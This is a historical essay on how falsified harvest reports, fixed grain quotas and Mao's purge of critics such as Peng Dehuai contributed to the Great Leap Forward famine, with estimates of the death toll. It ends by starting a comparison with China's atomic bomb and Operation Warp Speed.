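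Even the usable iron could be expensive. A technical article from December 1958 covered 104 small works that used traditional methods, but not the furnaces of the masses. A tonne of pig iron cost these works 250 yuan on average, about five months' wages for an industrial worker. The cost ranged from 108 yuan at a works in Shanxi to 852 at one in Liaoning. The article's explanations for the gap included how regularly the furnaces ran and how far the materials had to travel.

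Zhou also reported that the small blast furnaces still in operation, each between 6.5 and 100 cubic metres, had a combined volume of 43,000 cubic metres. That means there were at most about 6,600 of them, whereas officials had been reporting 350,000 works less than a year earlier. Wagner infers that the very smallest furnaces were no longer in use.

Output from the larger plants kept rising for a while. The official figure for 1960 was 18.45 million tonnes of steel, more than three times the 1957 level. According to An and colleagues, output fell abruptly in 1961 to near its pre-Leap level. MacroPolo notes that China did not regain its 1959 output until 1971.

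### Useful work outside the steel campaign

Some historians have recently looked for worthwhile technical work in the Leap. Ho and Schmalzer (2026), in *A Revolution Across Art and Science*, bring together studies of factory innovation, tool design, weather forecasting, biogas and other fields in which the state asked ordinary people to contribute knowledge. They argue that the Leap changed how people produced knowledge as well as how the state extracted resources. They acknowledge the severity of the famine, which they estimate killed thirty million people, but object to treating all the records of these experiments as fabrications.

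Jongsik Christian Yi's chapter in their book shows how this kind of work could succeed. In the early 1950s the biologist Nie Dashu set up a research station among the fish farmers of Linghu, in Zhejiang, to fight diseases in their ponds. The farmers recommended three substances for disinfecting ponds, and Nie tried them on more than twenty fish farms. With lime, 9 to 14.7 per cent of the one-year-old fish died, against 23 to 63.9 per cent with badou, a local plant. When the farmers complained that his own treatment for a gill parasite was too fiddly, he replaced the carefully measured solution with ready-filled bags of powder. He also tested the farmers' belief that salt prevented disease and found no effect.

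Nie took local knowledge seriously and was willing to report that some of it was wrong. The steel campaign also celebrated local knowledge, but its organisers spread the furnaces across the country before finding out whether beginners could run them. But Linghu is only indirect evidence about the Leap, because most of this work came several years earlier.

At a January 2026 session of the American Historical Association, *Rethinking the Great Leap Forward*, Yang Li presented a study of a campaign for grassroots innovation in the pharmaceutical industry during the Leap. She found that tensions between factory managers and state directives held the campaign back, and that it did not create a culture of widespread innovation. At the same session, Xiao Sun argued that reorganising the textile industry had worsened existing economic imbalances.

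### Who left the fields

Estimates of how many people the Leap took from farming range from 16 million to 100 million, mostly because they measure different things.

| Number of people | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 38 to 41 million | The fall in the farm workforce between 1957 and 1958 |
| 16.4 million | Rural workers whom the government recruited to the cities in 1958 |
| About 17 million | People working in heavy industry in the countryside |
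| Almost 21 million | Growth in the urban workforce in one year, from all sources |
| 90 to 100 million | Everyone mobilised for mass campaigns at the peak, many of them temporarily |

Fan and colleagues estimate a net fall of 41 million in the number of farm workers, while An and colleagues estimate 38 million. These figures already include most of the recruits to the cities and the workers in rural industry, so adding those groups would count the same people twice.

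The largest figure is also the least precise. MacroPolo reports that about 100 million people, 40 per cent of the labour force, were making steel in 1959, compared with fewer than 4 million before the Leap. An and colleagues also give a figure of more than 100 million, but they include people working on irrigation and land reclamation, and they date the mobilisation to the winter of 1957–58. Most of these people must still have been counted as farm workers, since the farm workforce shrank by only about 40 million. A peasant who worked at a furnace in October and then went home would be included in the 100 million but would not be counted as having left farming.

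Wagner argues that the backyard steel campaign was foolish but had no major consequences, partly because it ended so quickly. He is persuasive about the iron, but the campaign's few months included the autumn harvest, and crops that nobody gathers in October are lost even if the workers return soon afterward.

The furnaces and mines usually took the best workers, according to Peng. Many of those left on the farms were inexperienced or physically weak. China had almost fourteen farm workers for each industrial worker in 1957, and three and a half in 1958. Leaders who toured the countryside that autumn found places where people had not harvested the crops properly because so many had moved to industrial jobs. An and colleagues attribute 28.6 per cent of the later collapse in grain output to the diversion of labour and other resources. In 1999 one of them interviewed a former commune official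 in Henan, who remembered 1958 as "a year of bumper crops without a bumper harvest". They suspect that even the revised harvest figure of 200 million tonnes for 1958 is partly a guess.

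## How false reports contributed to famine, 1959–1961

By late 1958 Mao and his senior colleagues believed that the harvest had roughly doubled, and they were seriously worried about what to do with all the grain. Mao proposed sowing less grain so that the soil could recover, and the country acted on this quickly, as Fan and colleagues describe. Farmers sowed 134 million hectares with grain in 1957, 128 million in 1958 and only 116 million in 1959, almost a tenth less than the year before.

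The harvest then fell from 200 million tonnes to about 170 million. Those figures imply that yields per hectare dropped by 6 per cent and the sown area by 9 per cent, so the smaller area appears to account for more than half of the loss. Its true share was probably lower, because farmers would have left their worst land empty first, and some fields may have gone unsown only because the workers had left. The cut in sown area is still the clearest harm from the false reports, because a government that knew it was short of grain would hardly have chosen to grow less.

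### More grain from a smaller harvest

Local officials kept reporting high yields in 1959, and the state increased procurement. Fan and colleagues put the increase at 10 per cent in one passage and 14.5 per cent in another. Suppose the villages grew 100 tonnes of grain in 1958 and the state took 30, leaving 70. In 1959 they grew 85 tonnes and the state took 33 or 34, about 40 per cent, leaving 51 or 52. The harvest fell by 15 per cent, but the grain left in the villages fell by more than a quarter, before counting anything the state sold back.

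The state also had more townspeople to feed, and it gave them priority. The urban share of the population rose from 22.5 per cent in 1957 to over 26 per cent in 1960.

Meanwhile, China sold more grain abroad in 1959 than in any other year of the 1950s and 1960s. In the table below, excess deaths are deaths above the number expected at the average 1955–57 death rate.

| Year | Harvest (million tonnes) | Net grain exports (million tonnes) | Excess deaths (millions) |
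|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 195 | 1.93 | – |
| 1958 | 200 | 2.66 | up to 1 |
| 1959 | 170 | 4.16 | 4.08 |
| 1960 | 143 | 2.66 | 10.12 |
| 1961 | start of a slow recovery | −4.46 (net imports) | 2.12 |

Grain exports in 1959 were only about 2.4 per cent of the harvest, but they would have fed about 20 million people for a year if a person can survive on roughly 200 kilograms of grain a year. State granaries held another 16.5 million tonnes in 1960. Some of that grain was needed to feed the cities, but Fan and colleagues think the reserves could have saved millions of lives.

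They also consider more ordinary reasons for the exports. World grain prices did not rise much in those years, and China had no serious trade deficit. The government later blamed debts to the Soviet Union in its propaganda, but the pressure to repay them came only after 1961. The extra exports did pay for extra imports.

Fan and colleagues' paper is a preliminary draft from 2016, and some of its figures are inconsistent. Besides the two values for procurement, it gives deaths in 1959 as 4.08 million in one place and "over three million" in another. It also gives net exports for 1960 as both 2.66 and 2.72 million tonnes, apparently because the larger figure does not subtract imports. These inconsistencies don't change the direction of any trend, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

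### Why the harvest kept falling

Hungry people cannot do a full day's farm work, so taking too much grain one year reduces the harvest the next. An and colleagues base their explanation of the collapse on this effect. They model a planner who is impatient to industrialise and believes that collective farms will be far more productive than family ones. He moves workers off the land and takes more grain from those who remain. When productivity instead falls, the peasants go short of food and are too weak to bring in even as much as before.

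To test the model, An and colleagues collected provincial data from published sources and from a survey of local archives and agricultural experts. They then estimated a production function, an equation that predicts a province's grain output from its workers, land and other inputs. They also included how well fed the workers were, the weather, the size of the collectives and participation in communal dining, so that they could estimate how much each factor contributed to the collapse.

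| Factor | Share of the fall in output (2001 draft) |
|---|---|
| Excessive procurement, which left workers too weak | 51.7% |
| Moving labour and other resources out of farming | 28.6% |
| Communal dining | 17.5% |
| Weather | 16.2% |
| Greater use of modern inputs | −15.8% (it reduced the fall) |

The top two rows add up to just over 80 per cent. The published version, *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang, 2005), attributes 61 per cent of the fall to the same two policies. A drop that large between draft and publication suggests that the result depends a good deal on how one sets up the equation, though both versions attribute most of the fall to the two policies.

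Communal kitchens served free meals, and peasants ate heavily in the months after the harvest. This left too little food for the planting season, when they needed their strength.

The Party blamed the weather, calling 1959–61 the "three years of natural calamities". An and colleagues cite a study by Kueh, who used independently collected weather records and found that bad weather contributed, but that equally bad weather in the past had reduced the national harvest much less. Their own estimate, that weather caused 16.2 per cent of the fall in output, would be about 9 million tonnes of the 57 million lost between 1958 and 1960. That is about twice the record exports of 1959, but much too small to explain the collapse.

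False reports play a limited role in this account. The planner began with a mistaken faith in collective farming, which seemed to work because output grew during the collectivisation of 1953–57. Claims of record output in 1958 then seemed to confirm that faith. With honest statistics, China's leaders might still have made some of the same mistakes, but they would have had a chance to notice them after one harvest.

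### Why people died where the grain grew

Sichuan, Henan and Anhui normally grew a lot of grain per person, yet enormous numbers of people died there. Meng and colleagues compared food production with mortality across rural regions and found that during the famine, unlike in other years, more people died where farmers had produced more food per person. They also calculated that the countryside as a whole had kept enough food to avoid a severe famine if people had shared it evenly.

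Reliable death records are scarce, so researchers also measured the famine by counting how many people in the 1990 census were born in each year. The census includes few people born in the famine years because many babies died and fewer were conceived.

They argue that the quotas took proportionally more from productive areas because they could not adjust to the harvest. An invented example with two provinces of equal population shows how this can starve the more productive one. Each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year to survive. The planner expects province A to grow 500 kilograms per person and province B to grow 250, and he wants everyone to have 280. He therefore orders A to hand over 220 per person, and sends 30 to B and 190 to the cities.

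| Kilograms per person | Province A | Province B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 500 | 250 |
| Fixed transfer | −220 | +30 |
| Food expected | 280 | 280 |
| Harvest after a 20% fall | 400 | 200 |
| Food left after the fixed transfer | 180 | 230 |

Province A still grows twice as much as B, but its people starve while B's have food to spare. The average is 205 kilograms, enough for everybody. A planner who knew about the bad harvest could take 195 from A instead of 220 and send B only 5. Both provinces would then have 205, and the cities would still receive 190.

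Fan and colleagues think the system could adjust when Beijing knew about a bad harvest, and they point to earlier years. When the Yangtze flooded in 1954, the state cut Hubei's grain procurement from 1.95 million tonnes to 1.5 million and sent the province 0.45 million tonnes. In each year from 1954 to 1958, procurement was about 24 to 31 tonnes lower for every 100 tonnes less that a province harvested. This relationship vanished in 1959 and 1960 and reappeared in 1961, at 17 tonnes.

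This is a good objection to the idea that the rules could not bend. But Meng and colleagues' account of where people died still largely holds, because the quotas were in effect fixed in 1959 and 1960, whatever the reason. If A's officials had reported a harvest of 500, the planner in the example would have seen no need to change anything.

However, how much a province exaggerated does not predict its death rate. Shandong overstated its 1958 harvest the most and suffered badly, but Guizhou, which exaggerated much less than most, was among the three worst-hit provinces, where excess deaths amounted to 5 to 10 per cent of the population. Yunnan and Guangdong exaggerated far more than Guizhou but are not among the nine provinces that Fan and colleagues list as the most severely affected. Perhaps one province's false reports caused deaths elsewhere, since they raised the national total on which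 Beijing based its plans. The actual fall in each province's harvest is a better predictor, accounting for about 61 per cent of the variation in death rates between provinces.

### Officials who wanted promotion

Career prospects help explain why some provincial leaders took more grain than others. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compares provinces led by full members of the Party's Central Committee with provinces led by lower-ranking alternate members. An alternate who was promoted to full member gained distinctly more privileges, status and power. A full member's next step was the Politburo, which was very hard to enter, so he had less to gain by impressing his superiors.

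Kung and Chen found that in provinces run by alternate members of the Central Committee, excess procurement was about 3 per cent higher and the excess death rate was about 1.11 per thousand higher. In a province of 40 million, that is about 44,000 more deaths. Political rank alone could explain 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate.

The Party did not assign ranks at random, so alternates may have governed provinces that differed in other ways. The finding concerns grain that officials actually took. An ambitious provincial leader could strip villages of grain while knowing how little they had grown. Pressure from above could therefore cause deaths even when no one was deceived, and better statistics alone would not have prevented them.

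### Who knew about the famine

Fan and colleagues tried to infer what officials knew about the famine in 1959 from how they moved grain. Beijing controlled how much each province sent to other provinces or abroad. From 1958, the provinces controlled how much they sold back to their own hungry villages, and they could draw on local granaries without telling Beijing. If provincial leaders sold back more grain where the famine was worse, they presumably knew about it, and if Beijing kept taking grain from those same places, perhaps it didn't know.

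They tested this with data from 28 provinces for 1954 to 1966. The table gives the results when they measured famine by how far each province's harvest fell below its 1955–57 average. They also controlled for population, urbanisation, procurement and rainfall.

| Year | Change in grain sent out of the province, per 100 tonnes of lost harvest | Change in grain sold back to villages, per 100 tonnes of lost harvest |
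|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | no clear change | +13 |
| 1959 | no clear change | +15 |
| 1960 | no clear change | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

In the flood years of 1954 and 1956, Beijing took much less from provinces with bad harvests. It did nothing comparable in 1959 and 1960, although the provinces were already selling more grain back. Fan and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures of the famine, including one that did not depend on officials. This was an estimate of how many young children had died in each province, based on a 1988 survey that asked roughly 460,000 women about every child they had borne. With this measure, they again found that the provinces responded in 1959 but Beijing did not.

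The evidence that provincial leaders knew about the famine is fairly strong. It is also damning, because they had enough information to begin relief on their own and still did not report the famine. The evidence that Beijing did not know is weaker. Under the 1958 reform that gave provinces control of their own sales, each province owed Beijing a fixed net amount based on the 1957 level. That rule might have kept shipments from responding to shortages even if Beijing had known about them. A government that knew about the famine but cared more about steel would also have kept taking the grain, so we cannot tell from the statistics whether Beijing knew.

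### Ignorance or indifference

Fan and colleagues therefore need other arguments that Mao was ignorant. They point out that the peasants were his political base, that he knew famines had helped bring down earlier dynasties, and that he eventually abandoned the Leap. At least a million people died between October 1959 and April 1960 in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan. Its leaders tried to hide the famine, and Mao heard of it only in October 1960. He then asked even his bodyguards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw.

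Bernstein's *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants* describes how delivering the grain quota regardless of conditions was the "first commandment" for rural officials in the Soviet Union. Some historians regard the Soviet famine of 1931–33 as Stalin's revenge on Ukraine and on peasants who resisted collective farming. Revenge would not explain the Chinese famine, which spread across the country and hit Mao's own province, Hunan, especially hard.

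Mao's 1958 proposal to reduce the sown area is better evidence than any of this. It makes sense only if he believed in the surplus at the time, because a ruthless leader who wanted to take as much grain as possible from the peasants would have told them to plant more. But it is little evidence of what he knew a year or two later.

Local officials sent Beijing a few reports of grain shortages in 1959, and the leadership told them to find their own solutions. A few months later the officials replied that they had the problem under control, when it had become worse. These replies misled the leaders, but the leaders had relied on the officials with the most to hide to check whether the shortages were over.

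Mao also knew that the Leap could cause deaths. Bernstein's *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) reports that in late autumn 1958 he strongly condemned the overwork and lack of food in the countryside, and acknowledged that they had led to epidemics, starvation and deaths. He also recognised that officials were driving peasants so hard because they feared being called rightists. He demanded remedies but would not give up the Leap. After the defence minister criticised it at Lushan in July 1959, Mao revived it and launched an even harsher campaign against rightists. Bernstein's subtitle calls this "wilfulness". Mao was responsible for the deaths in 1960 even if he did not know how many people were dying, because he had seen how officials treated peasants when they were afraid, and he made those officials afraid again.

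The historian Frank Dikötter goes much further. In a newspaper article, *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, he writes that Mao received many reports on the countryside, knew about the horror and pushed for still more grain. Dikötter's book *Mao's Great Famine* was the longest and most detailed study of the famine in English when it appeared, according to Ó Gráda's review, *Great Leap into Famine*.

### Mao's remark in Shanghai

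Much of the argument has centred on a remark Mao made at a closed meeting in Shanghai on 25 March 1959. According to the minutes, he said that people starve when there is not enough food, and that it was "better to let half of the people die" and have the rest eat properly. Dikötter cites this as evidence of Mao's insensitivity to human loss. O'Neill calls it irrefutable proof that Mao knew of mass starvation and condoned it, in *A calamity made by man*, a review of two books on the famine.

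O'Neill also quotes the sentence before it, in which Mao warned that spreading resources evenly would ruin the Leap. That sentence supports a different reading, defended by the historian Anthony Garnaut, in which the "people" in the remark were industrial projects. The country had started more projects than it had materials for, and on this reading Mao wanted to deny materials to half of them so that the others could be finished.

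The metaphor is grotesque given what followed, but the industrial reading fits the preceding sentence better. A leader deciding which steelworks should get scarce materials would worry about spreading them too thin. At the least, the remark is too ambiguous to prove that Mao chose to let people starve.

Stronger evidence from the same meeting is Dikötter's report that Mao ordered the Party to procure up to a third of the grain. That was only slightly above the usual share, and taking a third of a good harvest would have been harsh but not obviously deadly. However, the share was calculated from inflated harvest figures, and procurement in 1959 came to about 40 per cent of what farmers actually grew, well above Mao's limit. Mao was pushing hard for grain, and the false figures made his order far more dangerous than it would have been with accurate ones.

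The three explanations therefore cover different parts of the disaster. False information best explains why the leaders planted less grain and exported more of it in 1958 and early 1959. Fixed quotas help explain why the productive provinces suffered so much. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse by the second half of 1959, because Mao was punishing people for the kind of criticism that would have corrected his information.

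### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll range from about 16 million to 45 million. Fan and colleagues' yearly figures, from official population statistics, add up to 16.3 million for 1959 to 1961. An and colleagues cite estimates of 18.5 to 30 million by demographers and economists. James C. Scott, in the London Review of Books, gives 30 to 45 million. Yang Jisheng, a Chinese journalist who spent years in provincial archives, estimates 36 million, and Dikötter argues for at least 45 million.

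Estimates of the death toll vary widely, partly because the officials who hid bad harvests also hid deaths. The government released its population data only decades later, and researchers disagree about how many deaths the records missed. Some count only the three worst years, while others start in 1958 or continue into 1962.

Researchers also have to estimate how many people would have died without the famine. China had about 660 million people, so changing the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand changes the estimate of excess deaths by 660,000 a year, or about 2 million over three years. If the true death rate during the famine averaged 25 per thousand, a researcher who assumes a normal rate of 10 will find about 30 million excess deaths, while one who assumes 15 will find about 20 million, even though both agree on how many people died in total.

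Census cohorts avoid some of the problems with death records, but they don't distinguish babies who died from babies who were never conceived, so they cannot give a death toll directly. Even the lowest estimate of deaths in China's famine is more than five times the 3 million that An and colleagues give for the Bengal famine of 1943.

### The cost to later generations

Survivors had poorer health and lower earnings for decades, according to several studies that Fan and colleagues cite. In 2004, the provinces that the Leap hit hardest were still poorer than they would otherwise have been, according to *Central Planning Legacies*, an economic study that used three measures of the Leap's severity. Its results held after allowing for climate and how rich each province was at the start. Hard-hit provinces might have fallen behind for unrelated reasons, so the study also used political conditions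 during the Leap to isolate the part of its severity that came from politics. This works only if those conditions did not affect later growth in other ways, which is hard to rule out because the same party has governed China ever since.

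## How correction failed in 1959 and came in 1961

By the spring of 1959 Mao himself had started to rein in parts of the Leap. He condemned officials who seized peasants' property in the name of communism, and many communes returned property. On 2 July (not in November, as Fan and colleagues' draft says) the leaders gathered at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi, and many of them expected further moderation. One participant recalls in Time's *No Dissent* that the mood was upbeat and that he thought the Party would amend its radical policies.

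Mao opened by telling them that the achievements were great, the problems many and the future bright. They then split into regional discussion groups. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, joined the Northwest group and spoke seven times in eight days, as he recalled in *Memoirs of a Chinese Marshal* (1984).

Peng had doubted the harvest figures for months. At a meeting in November 1958, some colleagues put the harvest at 450 million tonnes and others at more than 500 million. Peng objected that it was smaller, and pointed out that the government could easily raise a low figure later but would be in difficulty if it published one that was too high. He gave way when Mao proposed 375 million. In December he visited Pingjiang county in Hunan and found an exhibition whose organisers had swapped the figures for 1957 and 1958, so that a fall in output looked like a rise. He then cabled Beijing to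 suggest buying 45 million tonnes of grain from the peasants instead of 60 million.

At Lushan, Zhou Xiaozhou, the Party leader in Hunan, told him how officials had made up the grain figures. Each time they reported their numbers, their superiors replied that these were "not final". After several rounds, the officials understood that their superiors wanted bigger numbers.

### Peng's letter

On 13 July Peng went to see Mao, but the guards told him Mao had just gone to bed. He wrote a letter instead and sent it the next morning.

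The letter is mild. Peng called the achievements of 1958 indisputable and thought China could largely catch up with Britain in four years. He was certain that the grain harvest had grown by 30 per cent, when the real increase was 2.5 per cent. His first criticism was that there were too many construction projects. The small furnaces, he wrote, had wasted materials and labour and cost the state more than 2 billion yuan in subsidies. He attacked "boasting and exaggeration", which had convinced everyone that the food problem was solved and had kept the leaders from learning the real situation. He blamed some of the mistakes on "petty-bourgeois fanaticism", but advised against looking for culprits.

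Peng did not mention famine or deaths. He came closest in a remark in brackets that some people still did not have enough to eat, which he gave as an example of China's general poverty. Yet he knew in June that Gansu, which supposedly had grain to spare in April, was seriously short of it, and that the navy and air force were helping to move food. Perhaps he thought these shortages were local, or perhaps he left them out to avoid provoking Mao. He does not explain the omission in his memoirs, which he wrote after his disgrace and partly under interrogation.

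### Mao's answer

Peng had meant the letter for Mao alone. On 16 July the Party's General Office distributed copies to the whole conference, and two days later Peng asked for them back. Zhang Wentian, a former Party leader, spoke in broad agreement with Peng, as did several others.

Mao replied on 23 July in his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959). He said that the mass steel campaign had been his idea, that it had sent 90 million people "into battle", and that he bore the main responsibility for the catastrophe it caused. He called himself a complete outsider in economic construction and told his colleagues to listen to criticism, even when it was unpleasant.

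He also made it clear that critics were in danger, warning that some comrades were only thirty kilometres away from the rightists. Investigators from the Chinese Academy of Sciences had found no merit in the communal canteens, and he ridiculed them for attacking one point and ignoring the rest. China had about 700,000 production brigades, the units below the commune, and he argued that if newspapers reported one mistake from each, the state would collapse.

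Mao even objected that critics of the steel campaign mentioned its losses before its gains, which he took as a sign of their attitude. Peng said that his own letter had put the gains first and that somebody had reversed the words when copying it.

The conference was about to end, but Mao extended it into a meeting of the full Central Committee. On 16 August the committee condemned Peng and his supporters as an "anti-Party clique". In a letter to Mao, Zhang said he must break with his "reactionary self of yesterday", and Mao had more than 160 copies printed. On 9 September Peng thanked the Party for criticising him and confessed to a bourgeois outlook. In his *Comment On P'eng Te-huai's Letter Of 9 September* (1959), Mao ordered the confession sent to Party organisations at every level, down to the branches. A campaign against "right opportunists" spread through the country.

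### A lower figure for the harvest

On 26 August, ten days after condemning Peng, the leadership publicly lowered its figure for the 1958 grain harvest from 375 million tonnes to 250 million, and its 1959 target from 525 million to 275 million. It had in effect admitted the exaggeration that Peng had complained about, but it kept the communes and the high procurement.

The new figures help explain why, because a harvest of 250 million tonnes was still 35 per cent above the official figure for 1957, and anyone who believed it would have thought the Leap a success. Even Peng believed a similar figure, since his 30 per cent increase works out at about 240 million tonnes. The correction had removed only 125 million tonnes of the original 175 million tonne error.

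The 1959 target of 275 million tonnes was further from the real harvest. The state took 40 per cent of what was actually harvested that year. If the target had been met, the same amount of grain would have been only a quarter of the harvest, less than the state's usual share.

Foreigners who followed Chinese policy could easily conclude, wrongly, that the Great Leap Forward had ended in 1959. *The Chinese People's Communes* (Gluckstein, 1960) dated its end to March or April of that year and called the next period in the communes' history a "Great Retreat". The book came out in the spring of 1960, when the famine was near its worst.

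The leadership had corrected the figure for a past harvest but punished Peng, who had explained why such figures were wrong. Local officials were about to estimate the next harvest, and they could learn more about what was safe to report from Peng's punishment than from the revised statistics.

### Xinyang

Xinyang was a prefecture of about 8.5 million people in southern Henan. It was one of the province's main grain areas and included Suiping, the county that had launched the first grain sputnik. Drought struck in 1959, and in early August Zhang Shufan, head of the prefecture's administration, asked county leaders for realistic estimates of the damage so that he could prevent a famine.

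After Lushan, the prefecture's Party committee asked the counties to project their harvests, and each county tried not to give the lowest figure. Zhang and others found the first total absurd and twice sent the counties back to redo their projections.

| Estimate of Xinyang's 1959 harvest | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Counties' first projection | 15 |
| Second projection | 7.5 |
| Third projection, which the Party committee accepted | 3.6 |
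| Zhang's own estimate | 1.5 to 2 |
| Later official finding | Less than 1.63 |

Eight of the nine members of the committee's inner circle thought 3.6 million tonnes was reasonable. At a provincial meeting in late August and early September, Zhang reported that figure and then his own figure. The province's leaders asked Lu Xianwen, the prefecture's Party secretary, what was going on in Xinyang. Lu summoned the county secretaries and asked for new projections, but at first nobody spoke. Zhang soon lost his post. This happened within weeks of Beijing's announcement that the previous year's reports had been too high.

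The province demanded 480,000 tonnes of grain from Xinyang, and the prefecture added 5 per cent. The total would have been only 14 per cent of a 3.6-million-tonne harvest. After the state took its grain and the villages set aside seed and fodder, about 82 kilograms of unprocessed grain per person remained for the year, less than five months' food. Even without procurement Xinyang would have been short of food, because it had grown only about 190 kilograms per person. It needed grain from outside, but its leaders could not ask for any while reporting a bumper harvest.

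The figures for one commune, Huaidian, are worse. Its leaders reported an autumn harvest of 23,050 tonnes, and the county set a quota of 6,000 tonnes, an ordinary 26 per cent of that figure. The commune had actually grown 5,955 tonnes, so the quota was larger than the harvest. Officials collected 5,185 tonnes, which left 21 kilograms for each of the commune's 36,691 people. Between September 1959 and June 1960, 12,134 of them died.

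As in Guangxi, officials who could not fill their quotas accused the peasants of hiding grain, and beat and tortured people to make them hand it over. At one commune, the prefecture organised a meeting to expose the hoarding, but the evidence turned out to be rice husks under a thin layer of grain.

Several people tried to report the hunger. Li Ruiying, who was married to Zhang Shufan, spent a month at a model commune that was supposed to grow 5,000 kilograms of rice per mu. She found that the model was a fraud and the peasants were starving, and she asked Lu for 105 tonnes of grain. Lu refused and labelled her a right deviationist. Another official went there, reported the same thing and was labelled a "vacillator". The secretary of another commune, Jia Xinyuan, later told investigators that he had set out for the county three times to report the deaths, but turned back each time for fear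 of being labelled too.

Li had gone to the commune in June, before Peng wrote his letter, so this fear predated the Lushan purge. But the purge made moderate policies more dangerous. That spring the secretary of Guangshan county, hoping to relieve the hunger, had sent a subordinate, Zhang Fuhong, to test a system that gave each household its own production quota. After Lushan the Party treated such quotas as right opportunism. The secretary denied that he had ordered the test, and he led the attacks on Zhang, who died in November after days of beatings.

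At least a million people died in Xinyang between October 1959 and April 1960. O'Neill's *The politics of death* describes how local authorities forcibly kept the starving from leaving. An excerpt from Yang Jisheng's history of the famine, in Facts and Details' *Xinyang Incident*, puts the toll at one resident in eight. Police turned refugees back on the roads, and post offices held letters that might have told outsiders about the famine.

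The South China Morning Post has described a defence of his conduct that Lu dictated to his daughter shortly before his death in 1993. He objected to the term "Xinyang incident" because mass starvation had occurred in many places that spring. He was right that starvation was widespread, which makes it harder to dismiss his conduct as the crime of one unusually cruel official.

### Going round the reporters

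In March 1960 the Centre was still issuing orders to strengthen canteens, though Xinyang's had been closing for months for lack of food. News of the disaster reached Mao on 24 October, according to Fan and colleagues, six months after the worst of the deaths there. On 15 November the Centre ordered officials to correct the "five winds", abuses that included exaggeration and coercion.

Sending his bodyguards to their home villages gave Mao another source of information. A report from a starving village normally passed through several levels of officials, and at each level it might incriminate the person who received it. A guard could walk into his parents' house and then tell Mao what he had seen. He depended on Mao for his job, so he was not fully independent, but he had no quota to fill and no earlier harvest report to defend.

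A few guards could easily have discovered a famine, though they could not have measured the national harvest. If people were starving in one village in five, there was about a 90 per cent chance that at least one of ten guards from ten unconnected villages came from a starving village.

Liu Shaoqi, the head of state and second in the Party, spent more than six weeks in his home province of Hunan in the spring of 1961. Fan and colleagues believe that this trip made him, and then the other top leaders, understand how much officials had inflated the harvest figures and how widely people were starving. Local officials would have found it much harder to stage a long stay in a place he knew than the leaders' earlier inspection tours.

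Mao also had sources outside the normal chain in 1959. Peng had toured the Hunan countryside, where peasants came to him with complaints. At Lushan he told Zhou Xiaozhou that officers and soldiers had also informed him about conditions, and that he had passed this on to Mao. The information therefore reached Mao without going through the provincial leaders, and Mao punished Peng, who had brought it. By late 1960 the evidence showed much worse conditions, and this time Mao was asking for the information.

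### The reversal

In 1961 the state reduced procurement again, although the harvest had begun to recover. It sent millions of recent migrants back from the cities to the villages, and farmers sowed more land with grain. Grain imports rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.81 million in 1961. China had been a large exporter in 1959, so net trade shifted by about 8.6 million tonnes between 1959 and 1961, enough to feed some 43 million people for a year.

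Excess deaths fell by about four-fifths in 1961. Fan and colleagues point out that villages kept less grain per person that year, on average, than in any of the previous three, and they take the fall in deaths as evidence that relief worked once Beijing knew where to send it. That is plausible, though some of the fall may be because the weakest people had already died.

O'Neill reports that Liu attributed 30 per cent of the disaster to nature and 70 per cent to human error. An and colleagues later estimated the weather's share at about half of Liu's figure.

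Liu discussed Peng at the meeting of more than 7,000 officials in January 1962. The official edition of Liu's works omits these remarks, but *More Edited Records* (Schoenhals and Stone, 1990) translates them from a Red Guard publication. Liu conceded that quite a few of the specific points in Peng's letter were factually correct, and that a member of the Politburo did nothing wrong by writing to the chairman. He still defended the purge, saying that Peng led a faction and had plotted with foreigners, and Mao interrupted to agree. Liu said that other people who had made the same criticisms had been entitled to make them.

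Schoenhals and Stone doubt the charges against Peng and think Liu was trying to keep Mao's support while winning back other critics of the Leap. Officials in the audience could now admit that the harvest reports had been false, but they had also heard that someone could be right about the reports and still deserve punishment. The Party cleared Peng in December 1978, four years after he died.

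## Two rushed programmes that reported accurately: China's atomic bomb and Operation Warp Speed

In the years when China's leaders could not find out how much grain the country had grown, they were also trying to build an atomic bomb. This was a crash programme, a project with priority, money and a much shorter deadline than normal. On 16 October 1964 the bomb exploded on a tower in the Xinjiang desert with the force of 22,000 tonnes of TNT. The government accurately announced the success that evening.

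The United States ran a crash programme in 2020 to produce Covid-19 vaccines, under a president who wanted one before the election. Its main result, that a vaccine prevented 95 per cent of cases, was also true. If pressure for speed were enough to produce false reports, both programmes would have produced them.

### Mao's ten-year deadline

Mao authorised the bomb in January 1955. In 1958 Mao thought ten years would be quite enough to make atomic and hydrogen bombs, according to Yu Daguang's history of the weapons programme, *我国核武器工程的开创* (2009). Soviet engineers helped build the main sites, and Moscow promised a prototype bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018). But in June 1959 the Soviet leadership refused to hand over the technical data.

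In July 1960, Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the programme, complained to Mao about this Soviet "stranglehold" in a report on science and technology. Nie was giving Mao bad news directly, though it was much safer to blame Moscow than the Leap.

The planners had begun work on two bomb materials, enriched uranium and plutonium. China's official nuclear history, translated in part by the US government as *Selections From 'China Today: Nuclear Industry'* (Foreign Broadcast Information Service, 1988), reports that when the Soviet Union withdrew, the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was basically complete but the plutonium reactor was little more than a concrete base. The planners stopped building the reactor, postponed a nuclear submarine and put everything into uranium. During the Leap, by contrast, the country started more projects than it had materials for.

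Historians disagree about how much the bomb owed to Soviet help. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, an essay that draws on several Western histories, concludes that the programme did not depend on it. That seems too strong, since Chinese accounts of the help include a nearly finished enrichment plant. Shen and Xia, in *Between Aid and Restriction*, also list a research reactor and joint uranium prospecting. The American weapons designer Thomas Reed (2008), in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*, credits intelligence gathering as well as rigour and hard work. Help and intelligence from abroad meant that the Chinese engineers had fewer setbacks to report.

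### Hunger at the weapons base

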